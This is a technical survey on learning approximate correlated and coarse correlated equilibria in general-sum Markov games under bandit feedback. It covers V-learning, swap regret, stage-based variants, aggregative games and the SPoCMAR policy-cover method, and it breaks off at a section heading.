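# Learning approximate correlated equilibria in general-sum Markov games with unknown transitions and bandit feedback

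## Markov games, correlated equilibria and the two kinds of feedback

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a model of several decision-makers in a shared environment, where their combined actions determine each one's loss and the situation they face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. It later became the standard framework for the theory of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error while other agents do the same. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent planning ahead, and one with a single state and a single step is a normal-form game, the payoff table of elementary game theory.

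The same players play the same game for T episodes. None of them knows the transition probabilities, and each sees only what happened along the path the group took. The aim is joint play close to an equilibrium. The theoretical questions are how many episodes this takes and how much reward the players lose while learning.

### The game and its values

The game has m players, S states and H steps per episode. Each state belongs to one step, so the state determines how many steps remain. Every episode starts in s₁ and ends in a terminal state where nothing happens. In state s, the players simultaneously choose actions, each from at most A options. The joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ) gives player i a loss ℓᵢ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the environment draws the next state from P(· | s, a). The game is general-sum, meaning the players' losses may be related in any way.

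*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) and *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) use this set-up. Much of the literature uses rewards instead of losses; a reward r between 0 and 1 becomes the loss 1 − r without changing anything else.

A small example will serve throughout. Two players with two actions each play for two steps. In s₁ they choose "left" or "right" and lose nothing. If both choose left, the game moves to state x with probability 0.9; otherwise it moves to x with probability 0.1. In the remaining cases it moves to state y, where each player loses 1/2 whatever anyone does. In x they play Chicken, the game of two drivers heading for each other, with these losses (player 1's first):

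| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | 1, 1 | 0, 5/7 |
| **Player 1 Yields** | 5/7, 0 | 1/7, 1/7 |

There are S = 4 states, counting the terminal state. Thechances of visiting x and y each lie between 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the players do. The reachability constant β, the lower bound on the probability of visiting any state under any policies, is therefore 0.1.

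A Markov policy πᵢ(· | s) gives player i's action probabilities based only on the current state and step. A history-dependent policy may also use anything the player observed earlier in the episode. The joint policy π is a product policy if the players randomize independently, and a correlated policy if they coordinate through shared randomness, meaning random bits that all of them can see.

Two functions record what a joint policy costs. The value Vᵢ(s; π) is player i's expected total loss from state s to the end of the episode when everyone follows π. The action value Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; π) is the same quantity when player i takes action aᵢ in s and goes back to its own policy afterwards. For a product policy made of Markov policies,

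Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; π) = E[ ℓᵢ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′; π) ],

where the expectation runs over the other players' actions in s, and Vᵢ(s; π) is the average of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; π) over player i's own choice of aᵢ. Some authors use Q for something bigger. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, attach one number to every joint action, which for ten players with ten actions each means ten billion numbers per state. The version here needs ten per state for each player, and a player can estimate them without knowing what the others did.

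### The decision process that one player faces

Hold the other players' policies fixed and player i is alone with a Markov decision process. In episode t its losses and transitions are the averages

ℓᵢᵗ(s, aᵢ) = E[ ℓᵢ(s, a) ] and Pᵢᵗ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = E[ P(s′ | s, a) ],

both taken over the actions that the others draw from their episode-t policies. This is the induced decision process. Its values agree exactly with those of the full game, so a player could solve it by ordinary planning if it stood still.

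The problem each player faces changes as the others learn. Suppose player 2 goes left with probability p and Dares in x with probability q. For player 1, going left leads to x with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and going right leads there with probability 0.1. In x, player 1's expected loss is q from Daring and (1 + 4q)/7 from Yielding, so Yielding is better once q passes 1/3. Once q passes 5/8, even Yielding has a higher expected loss than the 1/2 incurred in y, so player 1's best first step switches from left to right, although only player 2's second-step behaviour has changed.

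This drift makes it harder for a player to judge how it would have done with another policy. To do so, the player must weight its mistakes in each state by how often the other policy would have visited that state. Yorulmaz and colleagues point out that these weights depend on the unknown transitions and on the opponents' current policies, so the player doesn't know them and they change over time. The amount of change depends on the path length, which is the total change in the players' policies from one episode to the next. In the example, changing p by δ changes player 1's chance of reaching x by at most 0.8δ.

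In general, a player cannot guarantee low regret against opponents who may play arbitrarily. Erez and colleagues cite a lower bound from earlier work showing that, when transitions are unknown and an opponent can choose any Markov policy in each episode, a player's regret is at least of order min{√(2^H · T), T}. This bound is linear in T until the number of episodes exceeds 2^H. The positive results on low regret therefore assume self-play, where every player runs the same learning algorithm and the algorithm can keep the path length short.

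### What an equilibrium must withstand

Robert Aumann proposed the correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws the random bits of a joint policy Π and privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations form an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. The two notions used here differ in what a player knows before deciding whether to disobey.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the deviating player must ignore its recommendations altogether and commit to a policy π′ᵢ of its own. Π is an ε-CCE if, for every player i and every such policy,

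Vᵢ(s₁; Π) − Vᵢ(s₁; π′ᵢ, Π₋ᵢ) ≤ ε,

where Π₋ᵢ stands for the play of everybody else. In a correlated equilibrium (CE), the player sees its recommendation and may then replace it. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, formalize this with a strategy modification φᵢ, a rule that takes the history so far and the recommended action and returns an action. Π is an ε-CE if no such rule lowers any player's expected loss by more than ε. A rule may discard the recommendation, so the CE test includes the CCE test, and every CE is a CCE.

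A Nash equilibrium is a product policy with the same stability. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) notes that computing even an approximate one is PPAD-hard, already in two-player normal-form games. This means it is as hard as a large family of fixed-point problems that computer scientists widely believe cannot be solved in polynomial time. Allowing correlation removes that obstacle because standard mathematical programming can often find a CCE efficiently, which is the reason Chen and colleagues give for studying it. Learning algorithms for general-sum games are therefore designed to find CE and CCE.

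In Chicken, correlation can give both players a lower expected loss than the symmetric Nash equilibrium. The distribution that puts probability 1/3 on each profile except (Dare, Dare) is a correlated equilibrium, because neither player gains by disobeying. A player told to Dare knows that the other will Yield, so obeying gives a loss of 0 and Yielding would give 1/7. A player told to Yield knows that the other is equally likely to Dare or Yield, so obeying gives an expected loss of (5/7 + 1/7)/2 = 3/7 and Daring would give 1/2. Each player's expected loss is (0 + 5/7 + 1/7)/3 = 2/7, compared with 1/3 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where each player Dares independently with probability 1/3.

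The equilibrium extends to the whole two-step game if both players are told to go left in s₁ and the three-way draw is used in x. A player who follows the recommendations has an expected loss of 0.9 · 2/7 + 0.1 · 1/2 = 43/140, about 0.31, while one who goes right in s₁ instead has an expected loss of 67/140, about 0.48.

In a one-shot game with only two actions, CE and CCE coincide, because committing to Dare is the same as disobeying every recommendation to Yield. With a third action, they can differ. Suppose player 1 can also play Stall, which affects player 2 exactly as Yield does but gives player 1 a loss 1/21 higher, and the mediator recommends Stall to player 1 wherever it previously recommended Yield. Player 1's expected loss rises from 18/63 to 20/63. Committing to Dare or to Yield gives an expected loss of 21/63, so the result is still a CCE, but it is not a CE because player 1 does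 better by playing Yield whenever the mediator recommends Stall.

#### Markov and history-dependent deviations

Neither definition specifies how much a deviating player may remember. Erez et al. let deviations depend only on the current state and, for CE, the recommended action. Jin et al. and Yorulmaz et al. let them depend on the whole history of the episode, including everyone's past actions, which gives a stronger equilibrium concept.

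The distinction matters when the opponents' play is a mixture of several policies. Against one fixed product of Markov policies it makes no difference, because the induced decision process has an optimal Markov policy. As an example of a mixture, suppose player 2 goes left and then Yields in odd episodes, and goes right and then Dares in even ones. Player 1 always goes left and then Dares. Its loss averages 0.05 in odd episodes and 0.55 in even ones, so 0.30 overall, and no other Markov policy does better. But player 1 can do better by remembering the first step. It goes left, then Dares in x if player 2 also went left and Yields if player 2 went right. This lowers its loss by 2/7 in the 10% of even episodes that reach x, which averages to 1/70 per episode over the whole run. The gain is small because play rarely reaches x after player 2 goes right. In a longer game, a player has more time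 to work out which policy the opponents are playing and then exploit it.

Foster and colleagues consider guarantees against Markov deviations interesting but possibly too weak, because the best response to a changing sequence of Markov policies need not be Markov. The example supports their concern.

#### When a player learns its recommendation

The timing of recommendations also matters. In Jin and colleagues' definition, a player learns its recommended action for a step only on reaching that step, and it keeps receiving recommendations after disobeying. In the related extensive-form correlated equilibrium, designed for games drawn as trees, a player who disobeys receives no further recommendations, though the other players still do, as *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) recalls. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*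 (2025) describes a coarse version of this equilibrium, in which the player decides at each decision point whether to follow its recommendation before receiving it. This is still later than in a CCE, where the player commits before the episode begins.

*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies the most demanding arrangement, normal-form correlated equilibrium, in which each player sees its complete recommended policy before the first step. The two-step equilibrium above still holds under this arrangement, because a player who already knows it will have to Yield expects a loss of 3/7 in x and 1/2 in y. If the loss in y were 2/5, that player would go right and the equilibrium would fail.

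### From low regret to equilibrium

Regret measures how much a player would have saved, in hindsight, by deviating in one consistent way throughout. Let πₜ be the joint policy played in episode t. Let φ be a rule that changes player i's policy, and write φ·πₜ for the joint policy after the change. For a class Φ of such rules,

Regᵢ(T) = max over φ in Φ of Σₜ [ Vᵢ(s₁; πₜ) − Vᵢ(s₁; φ·πₜ) ].

The regret is called external regret if Φ contains the rules that discard player i's policy and substitute one fixed policy, and swap regret if Φ contains the rules that replace actions with other actions, state by state. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret against Markov policies, since "replace every action with Dare" is also a replacement rule.

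Now let π̄ be the uniform mixture of the policies played: draw t at random from 1 to T, then play πₜ for a whole episode. Suppose Regᵢ(T) ≤ εT for every player. An expected loss under π̄ is the average of the expected losses under π₁, …, π_T, before and after any change φ, so for every φ in Φ

Vᵢ(s₁; π̄) − Vᵢ(s₁; φ·π̄) = (1/T) · Σₜ [ Vᵢ(s₁; πₜ) − Vᵢ(s₁; φ·πₜ) ] ≤ Regᵢ(T)/T ≤ ε.

Low swap regret therefore makes π̄ an ε-CE, and low external regret makes it an ε-CCE. Each guarantee covers only the class of deviations that the regret was measured against, so regret against Markov deviations gives an equilibrium only with respect to Markov deviations. The first equality also implies the converse, that a sequence whose mixture is an ε-equilibrium has regret at most εT. Foster and colleagues state the equivalence in both directions for CCE.

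The player fixes φ before t is drawn, so the same rule must apply to all T policies. Erez and colleagues print their definition of correlated equilibrium with the maximum over φ inside the average over policies, which would let the deviator pick a different rule for each t. Low swap regret does not imply this stronger condition. Their swap-regret bound guarantees the version with the maximum outside the average. To see the difference, take the Chicken equilibrium as a mixture of three pure profiles. It is an exact correlated equilibrium, but a player who knew that the draw was (Yield, Yield) would Dare and save 1/7, an average gain of 1/21.

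The players also cannot reach π̄ by averaging their own policies separately. If they alternate in x between (Dare, Yield) and (Yield, Dare), the mixture never produces a crash, but if each player independently plays Dare half the time, they crash on a quarter of their visits to x. To play π̄ after learning has finished, they need enough shared randomness to agree on t.

In normal-form games, efficient algorithms keep external regret to order √T against any opponents, so by this argument the players reach an ε-CCE after about 1/ε² rounds. The argument also holds in Markov games, but low regret is much harder to achieve there.

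### What a player sees after an episode

How hard it is depends in part on the feedback. The literature works with two models.

| | Full-information feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **What player i receives after episode t** | The exact Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; πₜ) for each of its actions in every state | The states visited, its own actions there, and the losses it incurred |
| **Amount** | Up to S · A numbers | At most H losses and the path |
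| **In the example** | Player 1 goes left and Yields; player 2 goes left and Dares half the time. Player 1 receives 61/140 for left, 69/140 for right, 1/2 for Dare, 3/7 for Yield, and 1/2 for either action in y | Player 1 went left, lost 0, arrived in y and lost 1/2 |
| **Unvisited states and untried actions** | Covered | Nothing |
| **Name in Erez and colleagues** | Full-information | Unknown model |
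| **Name in Yorulmaz and colleagues** | Full feedback | Partial feedback |

Under bandit feedback, the player in the example has learned nothing about Chicken and does not know whether player 2 went left. If it had reached x, its loss would have revealed player 2's action, but only because player 1's four losses there happen to be different. Jin and colleagues let players observe one another's actions when they define histories, but they note that their learning algorithm does not use this information.

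Full-information feedback is a stronger assumption than it may look, because the action values depend on the other players' current policies and a player can't compute them from the rules of the game alone. Either someone must supply the values, or a player who knows everyone's losses and algorithms must simulate the whole group, which is possible in self-play when the algorithm is deterministic. Results in this model are about whether the players' joint adjustment settles down in the absence of statistical error.

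Under bandit feedback, each player has to estimate its action values from experience, and ε_Q denotes the largest error in those estimates. A player learns nothing more about an action once it stops trying it, so a common remedy is to keep every action's probability at or above some minimum γ. Each state-action pair then occurs with probability at least βγ per episode. In the example, with γ = 0.05, player 1 may get to test Daring in x only once in 200 episodes.

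## How V-learning finds equilibria without a reachability assumption

Until late 2021, only one algorithm for learning general-sum Markov games from played episodes had a known episode count, and it needed a central controller. The controller recorded everyone's actions and losses, estimated the losses and transitions of every joint action, and worked backwards from the last step, solving a one-step game in each state. According to Jin and colleagues, this takes on the order of H⁴·S²·∏Aᵢ/ε² episodes, where ∏Aᵢ is the product of the players' numbers of actions. That product grows exponentially with the number of players, and the controller gets data on a joint action only when the players choose it.

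The number of samples V-learning needs grows with the size of the largest player's action set rather than with the product of all the players' action-set sizes. A version for two-player zero-sum games appeared in 2020, and in 2021 three groups independently extended it to general-sum games: Jin and colleagues; Song, Mei and Bai (*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, 2022); and Mao and Başar (*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, 2021). Each player needs only bandit feedback and doesn't have to know that other players exist. None of the three results assumes a reachability constant β, and no player has to keep its action probabilities above a minimum γ.

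### A bandit learner in every state

An adversarial bandit learner repeatedly chooses among A actions and receives only the loss of the action it chose. Over n rounds, its regret is of order √(A·n), even if an opponent sets the losses to increase that regret. In V-learning, each player runs a separate learner of this kind in every state.

This sidesteps the lower bound of the previous section, by which low regret over whole episodes against arbitrary opponents can take on the order of 2^H episodes. A learner in one state faces a one-step problem, and there arbitrary losses are manageable. The work lies in joining the states together, which is the job of a value estimate V(s), one number per state. All estimates start at 0, the lowest possible loss. When a player visits s for the n-th time:

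1. It draws an action from the learner's current distribution, incurs a loss ℓ and moves to s′.
2. It updates its estimate of the loss from s to the end of the episode:
   Ṽ(s) ← (1 − αₙ)·Ṽ(s) + αₙ·(ℓ + V(s′) − bₙ), and V(s) ← max{0, Ṽ(s)}.
3. It gives the learner (ℓ + V(s′))/H as the loss of the chosen action, and the learner adjusts its distribution.

The update weight is αₙ = (H + 1)/(H + n), which favours recent visits. With H = 2, the weights of the first four visits after the fourth update are 1/20, 3/20, 6/20 and 10/20. With H = 20 and many visits, the latest 5% of visits carry about two thirds of the weight. Old visits get less weight because the opponents have since changed their policies and because V(s′) was still far too low at the time of those visits.

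The proof relies on the exact form of αₙ, which makes the weights that any one visit receives over all later updates add up to 1 + 1/H. An error at one step therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H when it passes to the previous step, and by a factor of less than e over the whole horizon. With a plain average, the corresponding sum grows like log T, so errors could compound by a factor of (log T)^H.

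The term bₙ is the optimism bonus. Jin and colleagues set it to c·√(H³·A·ι/n), where c is a constant and ι is the logarithm of m·H·S·A·T divided by the allowed failure probability. Subtracting it makes a state's estimated loss lower than the data suggest, by an amount that shrinks with more visits. The bonus is large in practice. In the two-step example, with c = 1, 10,000 episodes and a 1% failure probability, bₙ is about √(265/n). The loss in state y is 1/2 whatever the players do, yet a player's estimate of it stays at 0 for more than 1,000 visits.

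The learner itself handles exploration within a state. A common choice of learner is follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), which in its usual form gives each action a probability that falls exponentially with its estimated total loss. Since the player sees only the loss of the action it took, the learner divides that loss by the action's probability to make up for the rounds in which it tried something else. For rare actions, this would produce very large and erratic estimates. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this and biases the estimate downwards, so a rarely tried action looks slightly better than it is. This technique, called implicit exploration, removes the need for a minimum probability γ.

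### Reassembling a policy from the record

The players record the policies they use and output a procedure that replays them, rather than their final policies or the uniform mixture π̄ of whole episodes from the previous section. The replay works as follows.

The players first draw an episode number t uniformly from 1 to T. When they reach a state s, they look up the number n of times they had visited s before episode t. They draw one of these n visits, choosing the j-th with probability equal to its weight in V(s) at that time, and play the policies they used in s on that visit. They then set t to the episode of that visit and repeat the procedure at the next state.

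Suppose the first draw in the example is episode 900. In s₁ the players draw an earlier visit, say from episode 700, and play their policies from that episode. If they reach x, they draw only from visits to x before episode 700, and might get one from episode 610. One run of the output policy thus combines first-step behaviour from episode 700 with second-step behaviour from episode 610.

The value update explains this odd procedure. In episode 700, the learner evaluated its action in s₁ using V(x) at that time, which was based on earlier visits to x. The replay reproduces the play from those visits. Jin and colleagues note that, apart from the bonuses, the estimate for s₁ is a noisy estimate of the output policy's value.

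All players must make the same draws, so they share one random seed. Each then looks up only its own record. Given the drawn visit, the players randomize independently, so their actions are correlated only through the shared choice of visit. The players need no shared randomness or communication during learning.

### Why no player gains by deviating

Let π̂ᵗ be the replay procedure started at episode t, and let Vᵢᵗ(s) be player i's estimate for state s at the start of that episode. The main step of the proof shows that, with high probability, Vᵢᵗ(s) is at most the lowest expected loss player i could achieve from s by deviating while the others follow π̂ᵗ.

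The argument works backwards from the last step. After n visits, the estimate is a weighted average of the observed targets ℓ + V(s′), minus a weighted average of the bonuses. The average observed target differs from its expectation by at most order √(H³·ι/n), and the bandit learner guarantees that this expectation exceeds the average for the best fixed action by at most order √(H³·A·ι/n). The bonuses outweigh both errors, so the estimate is at most the average target of the best fixed action, which is itself too low because the claim already holds for V(s′).

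A deviating player may do better than any fixed plan by inferring which past policies the others are playing, as in the previous section. The proof covers this case by letting the deviator choose its continuation knowing the selected visit, which is more than it could infer. Its loss still cannot fall below V(s), so the output is an equilibrium against history-dependent deviations, the stronger of the two concepts in the previous section.

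For the other side of the comparison, the proof defines an estimate Uᵢᵗ(s) by the same recursion with the bonuses added instead of subtracted. No player computes it. It lies above the expected loss from following π̂ᵗ, so player i's gain from deviating is at most

(1/T) · Σₜ [ Uᵢᵗ(s₁) − Vᵢᵗ(s₁) ].

The remaining task is to bound the width of this interval. At each visit, the width is at most twice the averaged bonus plus a weighted average of widths at the next step. Applying this inequality repeatedly until the end of the episode bounds the sum of widths by a sum of bonuses over visits, up to a factor of e and a small term for first visits.

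Here the papers' way of counting states matters. They let the same S states recur at every step, so in their bounds S is the number of states at one step. An upper bound stays true if S stands for the total. A state with N visits contributes

√(H³·A·ι) · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N) ≤ 2·√(H³·A·ι·N).

The S states at each step share T visits, and the total is largest when each state gets T/S. This gives a bound of 2·√(H³·S·A·ι·T) per step and 2·√(H⁵·S·A·ι·T) over all H steps. Dividing by T and requiring the result to be at most ε gives T of order H⁵·S·A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

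### States that play rarely reaches

The constant β does not appear in this calculation. A state's uncertainty enters the sum only when the players visit that state. If they reach a state in 100 of a million episodes and its estimate is off by at most H each time, it adds at most H/10,000 to the average.

Optimistic loss estimates address the case where a state is rare only because nobody tries to get there, and a deviating player could profit by reaching it often. An unvisited state has an estimated loss of 0, which lowers the learner's estimated loss for any action that leads there from the previous step. Either the player goes there, and the estimate improves with each visit, or even the optimistic estimate doesn't make the detour worthwhile.

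If the game instead moves to x with probability 0.9 when both players go left and never otherwise, then β = 0 and a guarantee that divides by β is vacuous, but the V-learning bound doesn't change. If player 2 often goes left, player 1 can reach x by going left too, and V-learning's optimism leads it to do so. If player 2 always goes right, player 1 can't reach x by changing only its own actions, so nothing in x can make a deviation profitable for player 1.

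The same example shows that an equilibrium can be poor for both players. In the changed game, both players going right forever is an exact equilibrium, with a loss of 1/2 each. If they went left together and used the three-way draw in x, each would have a loss of about 0.31. In practice the learners start from uniform distributions and will reach x early, but the theorem guarantees only that they find some equilibrium.

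### From coarse correlated to correlated equilibrium

The proof uses the bandit learner only to compare the player's choices with the best fixed action. That comparison gives a CCE. To get a CE, the learner needs low swap regret.

In the Stall example from the previous section, player 1's external regret was negative, but it would have done better by 2/63 per round if it had played Yield every time it played Stall. A learner can keep making this mistake forever and still have low external regret, but not low swap regret.

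Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a standard way to build such a learner. The player runs A copies of an ordinary bandit learner, one for each action, and copy b proposes a distribution q_b. The player then solves for a distribution p with

p(a) = Σ_b p(b) · q_b(a),

draws a copy b from p, and draws its action from q_b. Because the action also has distribution p, one can treat b as the recommendation and q_b as the response to it. Copy b has low regret against every fixed action, so replacing recommendation b by a fixed action gains little. If copy b acts in n_b of n rounds, its regret is of order √(A·n_b), and the A copies together have regret of at most order A·√n. An ordinary learner has √(A·n). The extra √A becomes an extra factor A in the number of episodes, for a total of order H⁵·S·A²/ε².

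The unequal weights in V-learning complicate this construction. Song and colleagues point out that preparing a copy's next proposal right after it acts would require predicting when the player will next select that copy, because the weight depends on the timing. Their algorithm instead has all A copies make a proposal at every visit and uses the outcome to update only the selected copy. Their bonus is of order H²·A·√(ι/n), a factor of √H larger than that of Jin and colleagues, so their CE bound is H⁶·S·A²/ε². They attribute the difference to the two papers' slightly different swap-regret learners.

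### Stages in place of weights

Most of the technical work in the three papers goes into bandit learners whose regret stays low under the changing weights. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2021) avoid this work in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by dividing the visits to each state into stages. The first stage has H visits, and each later stage is 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before, rounded down. With H = 2, the lengths are 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13 and so on.

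V(s) stays fixed during a stage. When the stage ends, the player sets V(s) to the plain average of that stage's targets minus a bonus, discards all earlier visits, and restarts the bandit learner from the uniform distribution. Every visit in a stage counts equally, so a standard learner such as Exp3 is enough. The replay is also simpler, because the players draw uniformly from the visits of the last completed stage.

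Discarding data from earlier stages loses little, because a late stage contains roughly 1/(H + 1) of all visits so far, about the same share that receives most of the weight in the original scheme. The bonus for a stage of n visits is 6·√(H²·A·ι/n). Since n ≈ N/H after N total visits, the bonus is again √(H³·A·ι/N) up to a constant. The theorems therefore match the best earlier bounds of H⁵·S·A/ε² for CCE and H⁵·S·A²/ε² for CE.

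The two CE theorems define deviations differently, which isn't visible in their bounds. Mao and colleagues let a CE deviation depend only on the current state and the recommended action. Jin and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, also let it depend on the history of the episode. For CCE, all three groups allow history-dependent deviations.

### How many episodes it takes

The following bounds omit constants and logarithms.

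| | Episodes for an ε-CCE | Episodes for an ε-CE | Learner in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | H⁴·S²·∏Aᵢ/ε² | H⁴·S²·∏Aᵢ/ε² | None |
| Mao and Başar | H⁶·S·A/ε² | No result | Online mirror descent, weighted |
| Song and colleagues | H⁵·S·A/ε² | H⁶·S·A²/ε² | FTRL, weighted |
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵·S·A/ε² | H⁵·S·A²/ε² | Any with low weighted regret |
| Mao and colleagues | H⁵·S·A/ε² | H⁵·S·A²/ε² | Standard, restarted at each stage |
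| Lower bound | H³·S·A/ε² | H³·S·A/ε² | Any algorithm |

For CCE, the central controller's bound is smaller than V-learning's only if H exceeds S times the product of the action counts of all players except the one with the most actions. This can happen with two players and a long horizon. With ten players and ten actions each, V-learning's bound is smaller by a factor of S·10⁹/H.

The V-learning bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of players, m. By contrast, Song and colleagues recall that learning an approximate Nash equilibrium can take a number of samples exponential in m, even in one-step games with two actions per player.

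The lower bound comes from games with one player, where an ε-CCE is a policy within ε of the optimum. Finding one takes on the order of H³·S·A/ε² episodes in the worst case, so no algorithm for general-sum games can guarantee a better rate.

V-learning's upper bound is thus a factor of H² above the lower bound for CCE. Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of H to the incremental update, which adds the same factor in ordinary Q-learning. They think a finer regret analysis could remove the other. For CE, the gap includes an additional factor of A. Song and colleagues expect this factor because CE is the stricter notion, but the lower bound in the table doesn't show that it is necessary.

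### Games in which players observe an aggregate

Two papers from 2026 study whether more informative feedback lowers these numbers in aggregative games, where a player's immediate loss depends on its own action and a summary of the other players' actions, such as total electricity demand. Transitions may still depend on the joint action in any way.

*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) uses the summary only to set the length of the stages, with a longer next stage the more the summary fluctuates. Its bound for CCE is again H⁵·S·A/ε², so the aggregative structure does not improve the bound.

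The proof also has two problems. The algorithm multiplies the stage length by (1 + 1/H) and by a fluctuation coefficient of at most 1, then rounds down. Starting from length H, any permitted coefficient below 1 gives H again, so the stages need not grow and the bonuses need not shrink. The proof also uses a regret bound for its bandit learner, Tsallis-INF, that holds in expectation, but the argument needs one that holds with high probability. The simulation results, from a two-player, two-step fishing game, include payoffs but not the distance from equilibrium, so they don't show whether the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium.

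*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) fixes both problems by making each stage at least one visit longer than the last and using a learner with a high-probability guarantee. It also makes fuller use of the feedback. A player who knows its own loss function and observes the aggregate can compute the loss each of its actions would have incurred at that step. The player still cannot tell which states the other actions would have led to, so it has only bandit feedback on the loss after that step.

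The worst-case bounds stay at H⁵·S·A/ε² for CCE and H⁵·S·A²/ε² for CE, but the error bound within a sufficiently long stage of n visits falls from order H·√(A·ι/n) by at least (2·√A − 3/√2)·√(ι/n). This guaranteed reduction lacks the factor H because the aggregate determines the loss of only one step, while most of the uncertainty is about later steps.

A variant of the algorithm can remove the factor √A from the stage error if the player can predict the continuation value to within order H/√A. As stated, the theorem requires one prediction to be this accurate for every possible next state. This is a strong assumption for a Markov game, because it means the continuation value hardly depends on which state comes next.

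Mu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated power grid with ten households, five periods and three consumption levels. After 20,000 episodes, the most any household could gain by deviating from the current policies was 0.332, on a scale where total losses range from 0 to 5. The figure was 0.364 for stage-based V-learning and 0.372 for the new method without aggregate-based policy updates. The improvement was modest but fairly consistent over five runs. Independent deep Q-learning earned the households more on average, but its deviation gain was much larger, at 0.812.

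The theorem applies to the output policy, for which the gain from deviating was 0.138. The grid has 39 states per period, so at that accuracy H⁵·S·A/ε² is about 19 million episodes before constants and logarithms, nearly a thousand times as many as the experiment used. The worst-case bound is therefore very pessimistic, at least in this game. The paper gives no output-policy figure for the other methods, so it compares the methods only on their current policies.

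### What the players have when learning ends

V-learning outputs a record of the whole learning process. Jin and colleagues give its size as order H·S·T·ΣAᵢ numbers for all players together. With many players, this is far smaller than a table of joint-action probabilities, but it grows with every episode. Storing only the changes would take order H·T·ΣAᵢ numbers, since each episode changes a player's policies in only H states.

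The output is history-dependent, so players need more than the current state to execute it. Which past policies they use depends on the states they have visited in the episode and on the earlier draws. They must also receive the common seed before they begin. Jin and colleagues can extract a Markov policy in single-player and two-player zero-sum games, but doing so in general-sum games required a different algorithm.

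The theorems bound how much a player could gain by deviating from the output policy, but not the players' regret while learning. These two quantities coincide for the uniform mixture π̄, as the previous section showed. V-learning's output, however, combines parts of the policies from different episodes, so it may produce play that never occurred in any of them. Its equilibrium error can therefore be small even if the policies the players used while learning have high regret.

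## Learning equilibria that are Markov policies

A joint Markov policy is simpler to use than V-learning's history-dependent output. It assigns each state one distribution over joint actions, and the players draw a new joint action from it each time they reach that state. Since each state belongs to one step, the policy can still differ between early and late steps. This matters because finding an approximate CCE that does not depend on the step is PPAD-hard in infinite-horizon discounted games (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*).

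Markov policies are also easy to check for equilibrium. The other players draw their actions afresh in every state, so a deviating player can find its best response by ordinary backward planning. This also means that if no player can gain from a Markov deviation, none can gain from a history-dependent one.

Neither holds when the opponents' play depends on history. In the earlier mixture of odd and even episodes, player 1 gained only 1/70 by remembering. Foster and colleagues give an example with a larger gain. Player 2 picks one of two actions at random in the first step and repeats it in the second. Player 1 loses 1/2 in the first step if player 2 picks the second action, and another 1/2 in the second step if it fails to match player 2. Every Markov policy has an expected loss of 1/2. But player 1 can infer player 2's action from its own first loss, and if it remembers that action, its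 expected loss is only 1/4. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) show that the gap can be much larger in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*. They construct a mixture of Markov policies from which no Markov deviation gains anything, but a history-dependent one gains at least H/4.

The central controller of the previous section finds a Markov CCE, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of players. V-learning avoids this exponential growth, but its learners in early states train while play in later states keeps changing, so no single Markov policy corresponds to what they learned.

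The obvious remedy is to run the bandit learners from the last step to the first, finishing each step before starting the one before it. The players then need data from late states before they have learned how to reach them. Assuming a reachability constant β would solve this, because every policy would then reach every state often enough. Without that assumption, the players have to find policies that reach the late states.

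### SPoCMAR: building a cover of policies

SPoCMAR, the algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues, keeps a list of states that the players know how to reach. For each listed state it stores one joint policy that reaches it with at least a small probability. These stored policies form the policy cover. The list starts empty, and the algorithm proceeds in stages:

1. Starting from the last step and working backwards, each player starts a new bandit learner in every state of the current step.
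2. The players run each cover policy for that step for K episodes, and uniformly random play for another K. They follow the chosen policy up to the current step and then let their learners pick one action.
3. In a listed state, each learner receives the loss plus the fixed estimate for the next state, and the average of these sums becomes the state's own estimate. An unlisted state gets the estimate 0, as if nobody lost anything from there on.
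4. After the first step, the players assemble a joint policy. In each state it picks uniformly among the joint actions they took there during this stage. They play it for some further episodes and count how often it reaches each state.
5. If it reaches an unlisted state in at least a fraction p of these episodes, that state joins the list with this policy as its cover, and a new stage begins. Otherwise the players stop and output the policy.

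S here is the number of states at one step, as in the V-learning bounds. Every stage except the last adds a state to the list, so there are at most HS + 1 stages.

An example is the version of the two-step game in which both players must go left to have any chance of reaching x, with ε = 0.1. In the first stage every estimate is 0, so the players have no reason to prefer any action and move at random. They reach x in about 22% of episodes, which puts s₁, x and y on the list. In the second stage they learn to play Chicken in x, fix the value of x, and then learn which way to go in s₁. Even if they settle on going right, x stays on the list, and they can still use the first-stage policy to reach it when they need data.

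#### Why unlisted states do not matter

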